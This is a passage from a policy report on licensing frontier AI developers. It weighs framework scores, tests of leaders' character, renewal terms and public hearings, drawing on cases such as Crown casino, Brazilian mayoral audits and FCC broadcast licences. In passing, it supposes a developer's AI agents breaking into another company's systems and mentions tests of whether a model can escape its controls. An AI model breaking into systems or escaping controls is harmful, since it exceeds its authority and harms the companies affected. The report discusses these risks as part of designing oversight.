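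These scores do separate the companies, partly on matters that a fitness test should cover. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, so the low marks can't all be due to impossible standards.

Turning the scores into a decision would still be hard. A pass mark of 50% would have excluded every developer, while one of 18% would have let through about half, including companies with less than a fifth of the available marks. Stelling and colleagues also found that frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitments.

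More importantly, the scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not keep the commitments they document. Anthropic ranked first but still had incidents to disclose the following year. Its framework may still have been useful, because a worse one might have led to worse incidents, but the incidents show that a licensor can learn little about a company's conduct from the ranking.

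The VCGLR had noticed the same problem at Crown. It observed in its 2018 review that the company's extensive records showed a highly standardised approach, but not how anyone tested or debated difficult matters. An AI licensor could ask for evidence of those debates, such as the minutes of a meeting where a safety team objected to a release and managers' reasons for overruling the team. A company could doctor its minutes too, but it would have to make them match many emails and witnesses' accounts.

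Scoring might work better for comparing a company with its own past. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A licensor could require an explanation for every such change and check at renewal whether the explanation had proved true. It would still have to avoid rewarding long lists of promises. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

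### Looking for malevolent leaders

All these methods examine what a company has done or promised. In a 2020 essay, the researchers David Althaus and Tobias Baumann suggested also examining the character of the people in charge. They worried that malevolent leaders, meaning people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, could do enormous harm if they gained control of a state or a powerful technology. Because such people can easily lie on a questionnaire, Althaus and Baumann wanted researchers to develop tests that are hard to manipulate, which institutions could use to screen candidates for positions such as head of government or chief executive.

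A power-seeking developer might have excellent security, a detailed framework and no embarrassing incidents. If its chief executive intended to seize power, an accurate test of character might be the only part of the review that could reveal this.

No licensor could rely on such a test yet, and even a fairly good one would be misleading because malevolence is rare. Suppose five in 100 chief executives are malevolent, and a test identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag four malevolent people and nine or ten innocent ones. A licensor could reasonably investigate someone further because of a positive result, but not refuse a licence on that basis.

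The test could also be used against a troublesome chief executive, since outsiders would struggle to dispute a psychological diagnosis. The licensor would need to publish its method, let the person challenge the result and have somebody independent repeat the test. Some capable and harmless people would probably still refuse to take part.

Another objection is that democracies already have ways to restrain malevolent people, including elections, courts and the separation of powers. Althaus and Baumann concede that many of the most promising political safeguards probably exist already, though they see room for improvement. A company has fewer of these safeguards. A licensor could require some without diagnosing anyone, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive, or a rule that no one can release a model or copy its weights alone.

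The licensor could also question people who have worked for the chief executive, on oath and in private if necessary. Former subordinates might describe lies, threats or retaliation that would not come out in a polished interview with the chief executive. Some would have grudges, so the licensor would have to look for accounts that agreed with each other and with documents.

Even a perfect test of malevolence would have missed much of what went wrong at Crown, because few of the people at fault would have needed unusual personalities to behave as they did. Finkelstein blamed the influence of Crown's largest shareholder, but also a board that may have fallen "asleep at the wheel", executives who were indifferent to their obligations, and lawyers who knew that Crown planned to break the law and didn't advise against it.

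## Does periodic renewal remove the unfit or change how they behave?

Crown passed a review in 2018 that it should have failed. If a licensor reviewed AI developers repeatedly, it would have more chances to correct such a mistake, and developers would know another review was coming. Renewal could therefore remove unfit developers or make them behave better. Political scientists have long argued over whether elections can do both at once.

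### Choosing a better official or punishing a bad one

*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) defines an official as accountable to people if she has a duty to act for them and they can reward or punish her for how she does it. Voters can use that power to sanction or to select. Sanctioning means removing anyone whose performance fell below a standard, so that future officials work harder. Selecting means keeping whoever they expect to govern best.

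Sanctioning works best when all politicians are alike. Voters then lose nothing by replacing an incumbent, so they can set the standard that produces the most effort and dismiss anyone who misses it. A licensor would be in this position only if an equally good developer could immediately replace any it refused. That is unlikely with five to ten frontier developers, and the developers would know it.

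The threat of being voted out weakens once politicians differ and voters can tell them apart even slightly. By election day the incumbent's term is over, and punishing her can't improve it. Voters gain more by choosing whoever they expect to perform better next, so they treat her record only as evidence of what she is like. An incumbent who has been lazy can still win if her opponent looks worse, so she has less reason to work.

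A licensor would face the same temptation at renewal. A developer might skip safety tests for two years, then replace the managers responsible six months before its licence expired. A licensor that cared only about the future might well renew the licence, since the reformed company could be safer than its rivals. Finkelstein reasoned somewhat like this when he let Crown keep its licence under a new board. But other developers would learn that they could skip tests too, as long as they reformed in time.

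Unlike voters choosing a candidate, a licensor can be bound by statute to follow a rule. Congress could require that any developer that deliberately misled the licensor lose its licence for two years, regardless of any reforms it had made since. This would sometimes exclude a company that had become safe, but the threat would be less believable if the licensor could make exceptions.

Selecting and sanctioning also conflict less over dishonesty than over faults a developer can fix, such as poor security. A lie to the licensor deserves punishment and is evidence that the developer is unfit, so refusing renewal serves both purposes.

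### When unfit developers behave well

A simple model of two terms in office shows how discipline can get in the way of screening. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, use it to explain the behaviour of mayors. In his first term, a corrupt mayor can make a private gain, *r*, and lose the next election, or he can behave honestly and win it. He behaves honestly if

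*r* ≤ δ(μ + E)

where μ is the average gain he expects to be able to make in the next term, E is the satisfaction of holding office, and δ is a number below one that reflects how much less he values the future than the present.

This mayor holds back partly for the chance to steal later. An unfit developer might likewise behave well during its first licence so that it would still be licensed when its models were worth misusing. In the mayoral model, the temptations in both terms come from the same distribution, but a developer's temptations would probably grow as its models became more capable. Its conduct in an early term could therefore be a poor guide to its conduct in a later one.

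Good behaviour by unfit developers also makes them harder to identify. If π is the share of developers that are fit, and λ is the chance that an unfit one behaves well, the probability that a developer with a clean record is fit is

π / (π + (1 − π)λ).

In the earlier illustration, eight of ten developers are fit. If fear of refusal makes unfit developers behave well 25% of the time (an assumed figure), a clean record raises the probability that a developer is fit from 80% to 94%, but to only 84% if fear makes them behave well 75% of the time. If every developer badly wanted to keep its licence, all of them might behave well, and the licensor would renew every licence without discovering which holders were unfit.

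The public would be safe under that arrangement as long as the licence was worth more to a developer than anything it could gain from misconduct. That protection would end if a developer expected to go bankrupt before its next renewal, or thought its next model would make it too powerful to be refused a licence. A power-seeking developer is the most likely to reach that point, and regulators would have no warning because its record would be clean.

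More rounds of review can help. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who repeatedly decide whether to replace officials, some of whom always work hard while others are opportunists. In the model, good results are always attainable in the long run. Where conditions favour incentives, opportunists may work hard indefinitely or shirk some of the time. Where conditions don't, voters never fully discipline opportunists and have to rely on finding officials who always work hard. But a licensor with ten developers might not have enough rounds to reach these long-run results, and one bad developer could do great harm in the meantime.

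*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that identical electoral rules can produce different amounts of accountability, because more than one pattern of behaviour can sustain itself. Even a well-drafted licensing law could therefore produce different results in two countries if developers in only one of them expected easy renewal.

### Brazilian mayors in their last term

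Brazil provides unusually good evidence on whether officials behave better when they can be re-elected. Since 1997, its constitution has let mayors serve two consecutive terms but not three. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending about 10 to 15 auditors to each to examine how mayors had spent federal money.

Ferraz and Finan read the audit reports for 476 municipalities and added up the money involved in rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated bills. In the 270 municipalities with first-term mayors, who could run again, corruption affected 5.5% of the audited money. In the 206 with second-term mayors, it affected 7.4%. They put the reduction among first-term mayors at 27%. Adjusting for the characteristics of the mayors and municipalities widened the gap from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

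Second-term mayors might have stolen more for other reasons. Towns that re-elect their mayors may tolerate corruption, so Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the incumbent had narrowly won in 2000 with towns where he had narrowly lost. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, although the lowest estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Mayors who win twice may also be more skilled at both politics and stealing, but second-term mayors stole more than first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, by 4 points. They also stole more than first-term mayors who had held the office before, so experience is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

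This is good evidence that the prospect of another term changes behaviour, but the effect was limited. First-term mayors still lost more than a twentieth of the audited money to corruption, and they behaved better than second-term mayors only where voters were likely to notice. In 366 municipalities, Ferraz and Finan counted irregularities that voters would find harder to see, such as inviting too few bids or spending health money on teachers' salaries, and found no significant difference between the two groups. A developer facing renewal might similarly improve its published safety reports while neglecting how staff use unreleased models.

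In their first year, first-term mayors were 5.8 points less likely than second-term mayors to obtain a federal grant for public works. By the election year, the gap had shifted 14 points in first-term mayors' favour. Experience might explain some of the early gap, but not why they overtook second-term mayors as the vote approached. Developers might also work hardest just before renewal, so a licensor would learn more from an unannounced inspection in the middle of the term.

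The possibility of re-election had little effect on corruption in municipalities with local media or a public prosecutor, but reduced it by 9 points where there were no local media. Other forms of scrutiny can apparently substitute in part for the prospect of re-election. Renewal might therefore have less effect on a developer that prosecutors, insurers and journalists already watch closely than on one that receives little scrutiny.

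AI developers may have much less reason to fear removal than Brazilian mayors did. Only about 40% of Brazil's mayors had won re-election since the rules changed. A licensor might be far more reluctant than voters to act, because it would have to refuse to renew the licence of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Judges without opponents

In 20 American states, supreme court justices face retention elections, in which voters decide whether to keep a judge who has no opponent. Justices rarely lose these elections. Ballotpedia's *Only nine state supreme court justices have lost retention elections since 1990* reports that the average justice wins 71% of the vote. The most recent to lose was Yvonne Kauger of Oklahoma, in 2024.

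Judges lose more often when somebody runs against them. According to Ballotpedia (2020), 152 of the 155 justices (98%) who faced retention elections between 2008 and 2019 won. In other kinds of election since 2008, 176 of 196 incumbents (90%) won. States that hold contested elections may differ in other ways, but an opponent has a reason to look for the incumbent's faults and tell voters about them.

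The low rate of removal is partly deliberate, because the states that adopted retention elections wanted to protect judges from politics. LSE's *In many states simple elections to keep or fire judges have become* (2019) quotes a legal academic who says retention elections are "designed to minimize the risk of non-retention". Often, more than a quarter of voters skip the question about judges. Removal also depends on the pass mark. Thomas Kilbride lost his seat in Illinois in 2020, although a majority voted to keep him, because the state requires 60% of the vote.

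An AI licensor with ten licence holders on three-year terms would refuse to renew one developer's licence about every 15 years if it refused as rarely as voters remove judges who run unopposed. At the rate for other judicial elections, it would refuse one every three years. Neither rate would measure how well the remaining developers behaved, just as Ballotpedia's figures don't measure how well the remaining judges behave.

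Voters can also remove judges for the wrong reasons. In 2010 Iowans dismissed three justices after their court had allowed same-sex marriage. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, argue that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials but can encourage them to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. An AI developer might similarly pander to its licensor by spending heavily on precautions that impress officials while putting off duller work that would do more for safety.

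### Broadcasters and the exception of RKO

Unlike judges in retention elections, American television broadcasters could once face a rival for their licence at renewal, which came every three years. But the FCC came to weigh a decent record heavily in the incumbent's favour, an advantage lawyers called a renewal expectancy. The commission had some reason for this, since few companies would invest in a station they might lose in three years despite running it well.

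The FCC also gave less weight to diversity of ownership when renewing a licence than when first granting one, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1978. Congress protected incumbents further in 1996 by extending licence terms to as long as eight years and forbidding the FCC to consider rival applicants until it had decided against the incumbent.

RKO General, a subsidiary of the General Tire & Rubber Company, is one of the few large broadcasters to have lost a licence at renewal. Its case began in 1965, when a rival opposed renewal of its Los Angeles station's licence. Other rivals later challenged its Boston station, accusing RKO of reciprocal trading, in which companies agree to buy from each other. In June 1974 an administrative judge found that RKO had engaged in the practice but recommended renewing its Boston licence.

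RKO might have kept all its stations if another agency had not been investigating its parent, General Tire. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was looking into bribery and false accounting by large companies. In December 1975 one of the Boston rivals asked the FCC to reopen the case because of General Tire's conduct. RKO replied that the accusations had "no factual or legal foundation". But General Tire's settlement with the SEC required it to review its own operations, and in July 1977 it published a report admitting extensive misconduct.

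In June 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO's licences in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. The following year a federal appeals court upheld only the Boston refusal, because RKO had not been candid with the FCC, and sent the other two cases back. Judge Mikva (1981), in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that the FCC had punished trading practices from the early 1960s under a standard it had not clearly stated at the time, and had concluded, without giving RKO a hearing, that its false financial reports were deliberate. The Supreme Court declined to hear RKO's appeal in April 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet* (1982).

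Unlike most broadcasters, RKO had rivals who fought for its channels for more than a decade, and a parent company that an outside agency had forced to confess. As with Crown, the most damaging evidence came from outside the licensor's own review. An AI licensor would have nothing comparable to a channel to offer a successful challenger, unless the law limited the number of licences. Competitors might still report a developer's faults to win its customers, but they would have less to gain than RKO's rivals did.

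A renewal dispute can also far outlast the licence term at stake. RKO applied for a three-year renewal of its Los Angeles licence nearly ten years before Judge Davis ruled on it in 1975. The licence was still in dispute in December 1981, and RKO kept broadcasting throughout. In those 16 years, an AI developer could train about 50 models one after another, at 116 days per training run.

### Why security clearances no longer wait for a date

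The US government has had a similar problem with the people it trusts with secrets. It used to reinvestigate holders of top secret clearances about every five years and holders of secret clearances every ten. In between, it relied largely on employees and their managers to report any trouble.

In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret-level security clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Navy had cleared him in 2008, and police had arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his ceiling. His next routine background investigation was years away. By 2018 the US government had a backlog of more than 700,000 investigations, so even scheduled checks were running late.

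The government has since moved to continuous vetting. Computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records for every enrolled person, and investigators follow up on alerts. They can learn of an arrest within days instead of years, and they spend less time re-examining people whose circumstances haven't changed.

Continuous vetting still misses misconduct that leaves no trace in those records. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, after the Defense Department had enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his work, but some of them failed to report it properly.

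Continuous vetting would be harder to set up for AI developers than for individuals. Courts and banks already keep independent records about individuals, but outside records on a developer, such as cloud companies' logs, wouldn't show whether its managers had overruled the safety team.

### How long should an AI licence last?

The right length for a licence depends partly on how quickly the holder's work changes. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to estimate that the length of the tasks AI could do was doubling about every four months. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. The table shows what would happen if this doubling continued, starting from a one-hour task.

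| Licence term | Doublings | Length of task at renewal | Training runs of 116 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 hours | 6 |
| 3 years | 9 | 512 hours | 9 |
| 10 years | 30 | 1.1 billion hours | 31 |

Over three years, task length would grow by a factor of 512, from an hour to about 13 working weeks. Over ten years, it would grow to more than 120,000 years, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far. Even the three-year factor would drop to about 35 if each doubling took seven months. Task length also doesn't measure danger, so a 512-fold increase wouldn't necessarily make a model 512 times as dangerous.

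A developer that could control its models at the start of a three-year term might not be able to by the end. Its honesty and ownership would probably change more slowly. A licensor could therefore examine the owners and managers every two or three years, but test the developer's security and its control over its models before each large increase in capability.

The threat of losing a licence also deters less when renewal is far away. Suppose that a developer can save $500 million by neglecting security, but that this adds 15 percentage points to its chance of losing a licence worth $10 billion at renewal. The expected loss is $1.5 billion. If the developer discounts future money by 20% a year, that loss is worth about $870 million today when renewal is three years away, which is more than the developer saves. When renewal is ten years away, the loss is worth only about $240 million, so the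 developer gains by neglecting security. On these assumed figures, the ten-year charters that Jayapal proposes would need a strong power of revocation between renewals.

Very short licence terms also cause problems. If each review took nine months, a developer with a one-year licence would be under review most of the time. The licensor would also have less time for each case, and a company might hesitate to build an expensive data centre if it could lose the right to use it within a year.

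One advantage of a fixed renewal date over other kinds of review is that somebody has to make a decision even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. But a developer's managers can prepare for the date, and a fault that appears the week after renewal could go unexamined for years.

The licensor could respond to problems sooner if certain events triggered a review before the next renewal. It could reopen a licence when the developer changed owners, its head of security resigned or one of its AI agents broke into another company's systems. However, the developer would often be the first to know about such an event and might hide it. A gradual decline, such as the loss of experienced safety staff one at a time, might never trigger a review.

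Inspectors who were always present, like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, would be more likely to notice that decline. Some evidence from Brazil suggests that inspection and periodic judgement can reinforce each other. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* estimates that the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 a year per municipality, and suggests that they may have done so partly by helping voters choose better mayors and partly by making mayors more afraid of losing office. But inspectors can grow too friendly with the people they watch. Without a deadline, they can also report the same weakness every month while nobody acts on it.

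A licensor would therefore do best with a fixed term of two or three years, inspections throughout, and the power to reopen a licence early. The law would also have to say what happens if a licence expires before its renewal is decided. A developer could gain years by delaying if the old licence continued, as RKO's did, but officials could shut a company down by doing nothing if it lapsed. One compromise would let the developer keep running its existing models but not train a more capable one, and let it ask a court to set a deadline if the licensor was causing the delay.

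## Does public scrutiny lead to better decisions?

Under the full proposal, the licensor would work in public, although it could also renew licences every two or three years in private. Openness lets outsiders check the licensor's reasoning and can bring in evidence that it lacks or has ignored. It can also push the licensor towards the popular decision, which helps only when the public is right.

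### The viewers who challenged WLBT

In the early 1960s WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, employed no black people, although they made up more than 40% of its audience. Its manager argued on air against admitting the first black student to the University of Mississippi. FCC policy required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial questions, but the station repeatedly refused airtime to Medgar Evers, who led the state's main civil rights organisation (Mills, *Changing Channels*, 2004).

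The FCC had known about such complaints for years. The first dated from 1955, when WLBT allegedly cut off a network programme about race relations and showed a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". In 1958 the FCC decided that the station's failures were isolated and renewed its licence for the usual three years.

In 1964 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, trained white residents of Jackson to monitor a week of WLBT's programmes. The church and two black civil rights leaders then asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. The commission replied that viewers had no right to take part, because only people who faced financial loss or electrical interference could do so. It voted 4–2 to renew the licence for a probationary year, hoping the station would improve.

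The church and its allies appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the court gave representatives of the audience the right to take part in licence renewals. Judge Warren Burger reasoned that the FCC couldn't watch thousands of stations itself, and that competitors might not complain either, because they might prefer a weak rival or have a quiet agreement not to oppose each other's licences. He wrote that the FCC had chosen to "post the Wolf to guard the Sheep", and he saw little basis for its hope that WLBT would improve, since the station still denied doing anything wrong.

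The commission had feared that a crowd of objectors would overwhelm it, but nobody else asked to join the case. The hearing in Jackson in May 1967 still went badly for the viewers. The examiner called their monitoring study worthless. He made them prove the station unfit, when the station should have had to prove that it deserved renewal. Lawyers pressed black viewers for the dates of their complaints and the names of the people they had spoken to, which the viewers couldn't remember. In 1968 the FCC voted 5–2 to give WLBT a full three-year licence.

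The D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969) cancelled WLBT's licence. Judge Burger found the hearing record "beyond repair" and told the commission to invite new applications. He did not declare the station's owner unfit, and he allowed it to apply again. An interim operator took over and hired the country's first black station manager, according to Mills. The permanent licence went to a mostly black-owned group in December 1979, more than 15 years after the church's petition.

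The FCC had known about WLBT's conduct for nine years before that petition, so the viewers' new evidence probably mattered less than their ability to appeal. If the viewers could only have written letters, the commission could have kept ignoring them. An AI licensor could treat objectors the same way unless the law entitled them to a reasoned answer and let them challenge it in court.

The FCC's published reasons also helped the viewers. In its 1965 decision, the commission accepted that the station's record raised serious questions but renewed the licence anyway. Henry Geller, the FCC lawyer who wrote the decision, had argued for a hearing and later called its reasoning "really totally wrong". The law required a finding that renewal would serve the public interest. The judges could see from the text that the commission had found only that renewal would do so if WLBT changed its conduct.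 A one-line approval would have given them much less reasoning to examine.

An AI licensor would have perhaps ten companies to watch instead of thousands, so it would need less help with routine monitoring. Outsiders would also have less to offer, because the public can't see how a developer uses an unreleased model, whereas anyone in Jackson with a television could see what WLBT broadcast. Useful objections would come mainly from employees, researchers who test released models, and organisations that a developer's agents had harmed, such as Hugging Face. Burger's point about rivals would still apply, because the largest developers have all had incidents of their own and may not want to challenge a rival over one.

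### What voters do with evidence of corruption

Public evidence changes a decision only if the people deciding take notice of it. Brazil's random audits of mayors are a good test, because the results came out on different dates. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 205 municipalities audited before the October 2004 elections with 168 audited afterwards, all with mayors who could run again.

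On average, publishing an audit before the vote lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the effect varied widely. Where the auditors had found two violations involving corruption, publication lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by seven points, or 17%, and where they had found three, by almost 14 points. In places with one local radio station, two violations lowered it by 11 points, while a clean report in places with local radio raised it by 17 points. Voters apparently assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt and punished him only if he turned out to be more corrupt than they had assumed.

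Later experiments were less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, covering about 24,000 voters. The research teams had planned seven trials and agreed beforehand how to analyse them. Shortly before an election, each team used leaflets, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters factual information about how their politicians had performed.

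Voters who received better news than they expected became 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the incumbent, and those who received worse news also became more likely to support him, by 0.4 points. Neither result is statistically different from zero, and the trials had a good chance of detecting a change of about five points. The researchers analysed good and bad news separately, so the effects can't have cancelled out. The information didn't change what voters thought of their politicians' honesty or effort.

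Both findings can be right, because the information reached voters differently. In the trials, voters received it privately. Someone who gets a text message doesn't know whether the neighbours have seen it, and may never hear anyone argue about it. The Brazilian audits reached whole towns through local radio and the mayors' opponents. In one small city, a challenger showed the audit report on a large screen downtown, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

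Some direct evidence supports this explanation, but it is weak. Three of the teams also gave out information in public. When they did, good news had a large effect, driven mainly by one trial, and bad news still had none. Brazil's lottery did not determine which places had radio stations, so places with local radio may have differed in other ways, although Ferraz and Finan checked for several such differences.

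The two studies also measured different outcomes. Ferraz and Finan counted mayors who kept their jobs, while Dunning and colleagues counted votes. If 2% of voters switch from the mayor to his closest rival, his lead shrinks by four percentage points, and any mayor who would have won by less than that loses. The trials can't rule out an effect of this size.

Unlike a voter, a licensor has a duty to read the evidence. But just publishing a 2,000-page file online might have no more effect than the leaflets did. Somebody has to find the important page and argue from it, as opposition candidates did in Brazil. Burger expected the cost of taking part to keep most objectors away, which protects a licensor from frivolous objections but can also keep out a good objector with no money. The law could give recognised objectors access to the open file some months before the hearing, and funding for an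 expert to help them read it.

### Judges who sentence more harshly before elections

Public attention can also distort decisions. *Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that judges in Washington State passed sentences about 10% longer for serious crimes at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning. Departures above the sentencing guidelines rose by 50% over the cycle. Judges had an obvious reason to err on the side of severity, since 82.8% of respondents in national surveys from 1972 to 2006 said the courts were not harsh enough, according to the Spokesman-Review.

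Elected prosecutors seem to respond in a similar way. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that an election year raises prison admissions about as much as moving a district attorney from the 50th to the 80th percentile of severity within the state. The effect was larger in contested elections and shrank between 1986 and 2006, as the public became less punitive.

Not all elected judges behave like this. In *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, Dippel and Poyker found the pattern in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina but not in the other seven states they studied, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. The best explanation they found for the difference was how competitive the elections were. American judges generally pass sentence in open court, so openness alone probably doesn't create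 the pressure. Judges seem to feel it when a challenger could use a lenient sentence to take their job.

This is mildly encouraging for public vetting, because the members of an AI licensing body would probably be appointed, so no challenger could campaign against them. They could still come under pressure through the politicians who decide whether to reappoint them, so a single long term would be safer than a renewable one.

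Public pressure would not always favour safety. After a frightening incident, people might want the licensor to punish a company that had reported it promptly and handled it well. Millions of users might also object to losing a popular product because of a security fault they couldn't see.

The choice of renewal date could make this worse. The United States holds federal elections every second November, so a two-year licence that expired in October of an election year would always come up for renewal just before an election. The licensor could avoid this by having licences expire in odd-numbered years.

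### Judges who had to qualify again

Albania has tried something closer to public licensing. In 2016 it changed its constitution so that all its judges and prosecutors, about 800 people, had to pass a review or leave office. To stay, they had to explain where their property came from, answer questions about contacts with organised crime and show that they were competent, much as a licence holder has to justify a renewal.

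A commission of 12 Albanians heard the cases in panels of three. It held open hearings, accepted information from the public and published its reasons. Two public commissioners could appeal against its decisions to a separate chamber of seven judges. Foreign judges and prosecutors, in a mission led by the European Commission, could examine the files and recommend appeals.

More than half of the reviews ended in dismissal, resignation or another departure from office, whereas almost every judge in an American retention election keeps their seat. The most common ground for dismissal was wealth the person couldn't explain. The commission could compare a judge's account with land registers and bank records, which the judge didn't control, so it was better able to check what it was told than the regulator that relied on Crown for documents.

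The review also did considerable damage, because Albania lost senior judges faster than it could replace them. By 2018 its Constitutional Court had too few members to decide cases, and it took more than two years to recover. The High Court had the same problem, and its backlog grew to tens of thousands of cases. A licensor that refused several AI developers in the same year would need a plan for the hospitals and businesses that relied on their models.

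The reviewers also needed better vetting. One member of the appeal chamber had been dismissed as a judge years earlier, which should have disqualified him. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held that his presence had deprived a dismissed prosecutor of a lawfully established tribunal. In 2021 the same court had upheld the dismissal of a constitutional judge and rejected her complaint that the appeal chamber hadn't held a public hearing.

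Kenya vetted its judges more privately. Under its 2010 constitution, a board of six Kenyans and three judges from other Commonwealth countries reviewed the judges already in office. The board sat in private unless the judge asked for a public hearing, but it gave public reasons for its decisions. In April 2012 it found four of nine Court of Appeal judges unsuitable. Several judges challenged the board in court, and the Supreme Court didn't settle until 2014 that ordinary courts couldn't review the board's decisions.

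Kenya's experience suggests that reviewers can remove powerful people without holding open hearings. Both countries published reasons and involved foreigners with no ties to the local profession. These practices may matter more than open hearings, but two countries aren't enough to establish that.

### What a developer's file could show

AI developers have secrets that a licensor must protect, but many facts relevant to their fitness for a licence don't need that protection. De Mooy argues that classification should protect particular technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The US government has kept its own review framework secret, and it reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

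A licensor could divide each developer's file roughly as follows.

| Subject | Open file | Closed annex |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Owners, voting rights, directors, and who can dismiss the chief executive | Home addresses and similar personal details |
| Incidents | What happened, who suffered harm, when staff noticed and when they told the authorities | Flaws that attackers could still exploit |
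| Safety commitments | Each promise, whether the developer kept it, and its reasons for any change | Details that would reveal how a safeguard works |
| Security of model weights | The required standard, the inspector's name and the overall result | Network plans, access controls and specific weaknesses |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The type of danger, the tester's name and whether the model crossed a limit | Methods and outputs that would help someone build a weapon or attack a network |
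| Employees' evidence | The substance of each allegation and the company's reply | Names of employees who fear retaliation |

Outsiders could probably learn most from the commitments. Suppose a developer promised to test every model for the ability to escape its controls before using it internally. The open file would give the dates of the promise, the test and the first internal use. If the first use came before the test, any reader could see that the developer had broken its promise, without learning how the test worked.

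Security results are harder to publish, because thieves could use a failed inspection to choose where to attack. The licensor could hold back a bad result for 60 days, for example, while the developer made repairs. The delay would need a fixed limit, or a developer that never finished its repairs could keep the failure secret indefinitely.

### Who should hear the evidence

A public hearing works best for disputes about honesty and conduct, where witnesses may contradict the company. The WLBT hearing shows how easily a hearing can favour the side with more lawyers. An AI licensor could reduce that advantage by requiring the developer to prove its fitness and by questioning witnesses itself, instead of leaving objectors to build the whole case.

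In a closed session, there may be nobody to argue against the developer. Crown's private letters to its regulator about a draft report show the danger. Britain has a partial remedy in some national security cases, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates examine secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. In a licensing case, a special advocate could represent the objectors. But once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss the case freely with the people they represent. An advocate might therefore be unable to ask a former engineer whether the developer's description of its network was true.

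The open decision should at least disclose that the licensor relied on closed evidence, and summarise as much of it as is safe. For reviews of models, De Mooy would also limit the government to a published list of outcomes. The government could let the developer proceed, attach conditions, limit deployment, impose a fixed delay while it sought more evidence, or restrict the model under a named legal power. Even a heavily edited decision would then show what the government had done. If officials failed to publish the required reports, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could send the scheme back to Congress for approval.

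A citizens' panel would bring in people with no stake in the industry or the next election. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which several American states have tried, a panel studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for other voters. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* combines survey experiments on 13 of these reviews held between 2010 and 2018. Researchers randomly varied what voters read, then asked them true-or-false questions about the measure. These experiments test whether a panel's statement informs other voters, but not whether the panel would judge a company well.

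A panel of people chosen at random might be good at deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software, since engineers have no special authority on that question. It would be a poor judge of whether a data centre was secure. The licensor also couldn't easily show the panel the closed annex, because each member would first need a security clearance.

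The legislature could also vote on each licence, as the US Senate votes on federal judges. Voters would then know whom to blame for a bad decision. But legislators would face the same electoral pressure as Washington State's judges. Ten developers with two-year licences would also require about five votes a year, and few members would have time to read the files. Under ControlAI's proposal, the Senate would instead confirm the licensor's commissioners. Senators could then ask each nominee in public what a developer should lose its licence for, before the answer could help or hurt any particular applicant.

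## Do excluded people and resources stay out?

After a licensor refuses a developer, the company's engineers still know how to train a frontier model, its investors still have money and its chips still work. Byrd and other sceptics expect bad actors to ignore a licensing law, but a refused developer could also come back without breaking one. It has six main routes:

- A licensed rival hires its staff.
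- Its owners buy a licensed developer, or enough of one to control it.
- Its managers start a new company and apply under another name.
- It moves to a country that will let it train.
- Its model weights carry on without it, because somebody steals them or the company publishes them.
- It trains models just below the computing threshold, where it needs no licence.

Some excluded people and resources would do little harm if they returned. An engineer who leaves a careless company for a careful one may well do safer work there. But a licensor that never traces where people and assets went can't tell a harmless return from a dangerous one. Nobody has yet refused a frontier developer a licence, so the best evidence on whether those excluded stay out comes from financial advisers, police officers and hauliers.

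### How many people come back

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Of the 23 kinds of disclosure an adviser's record can contain, they counted six as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

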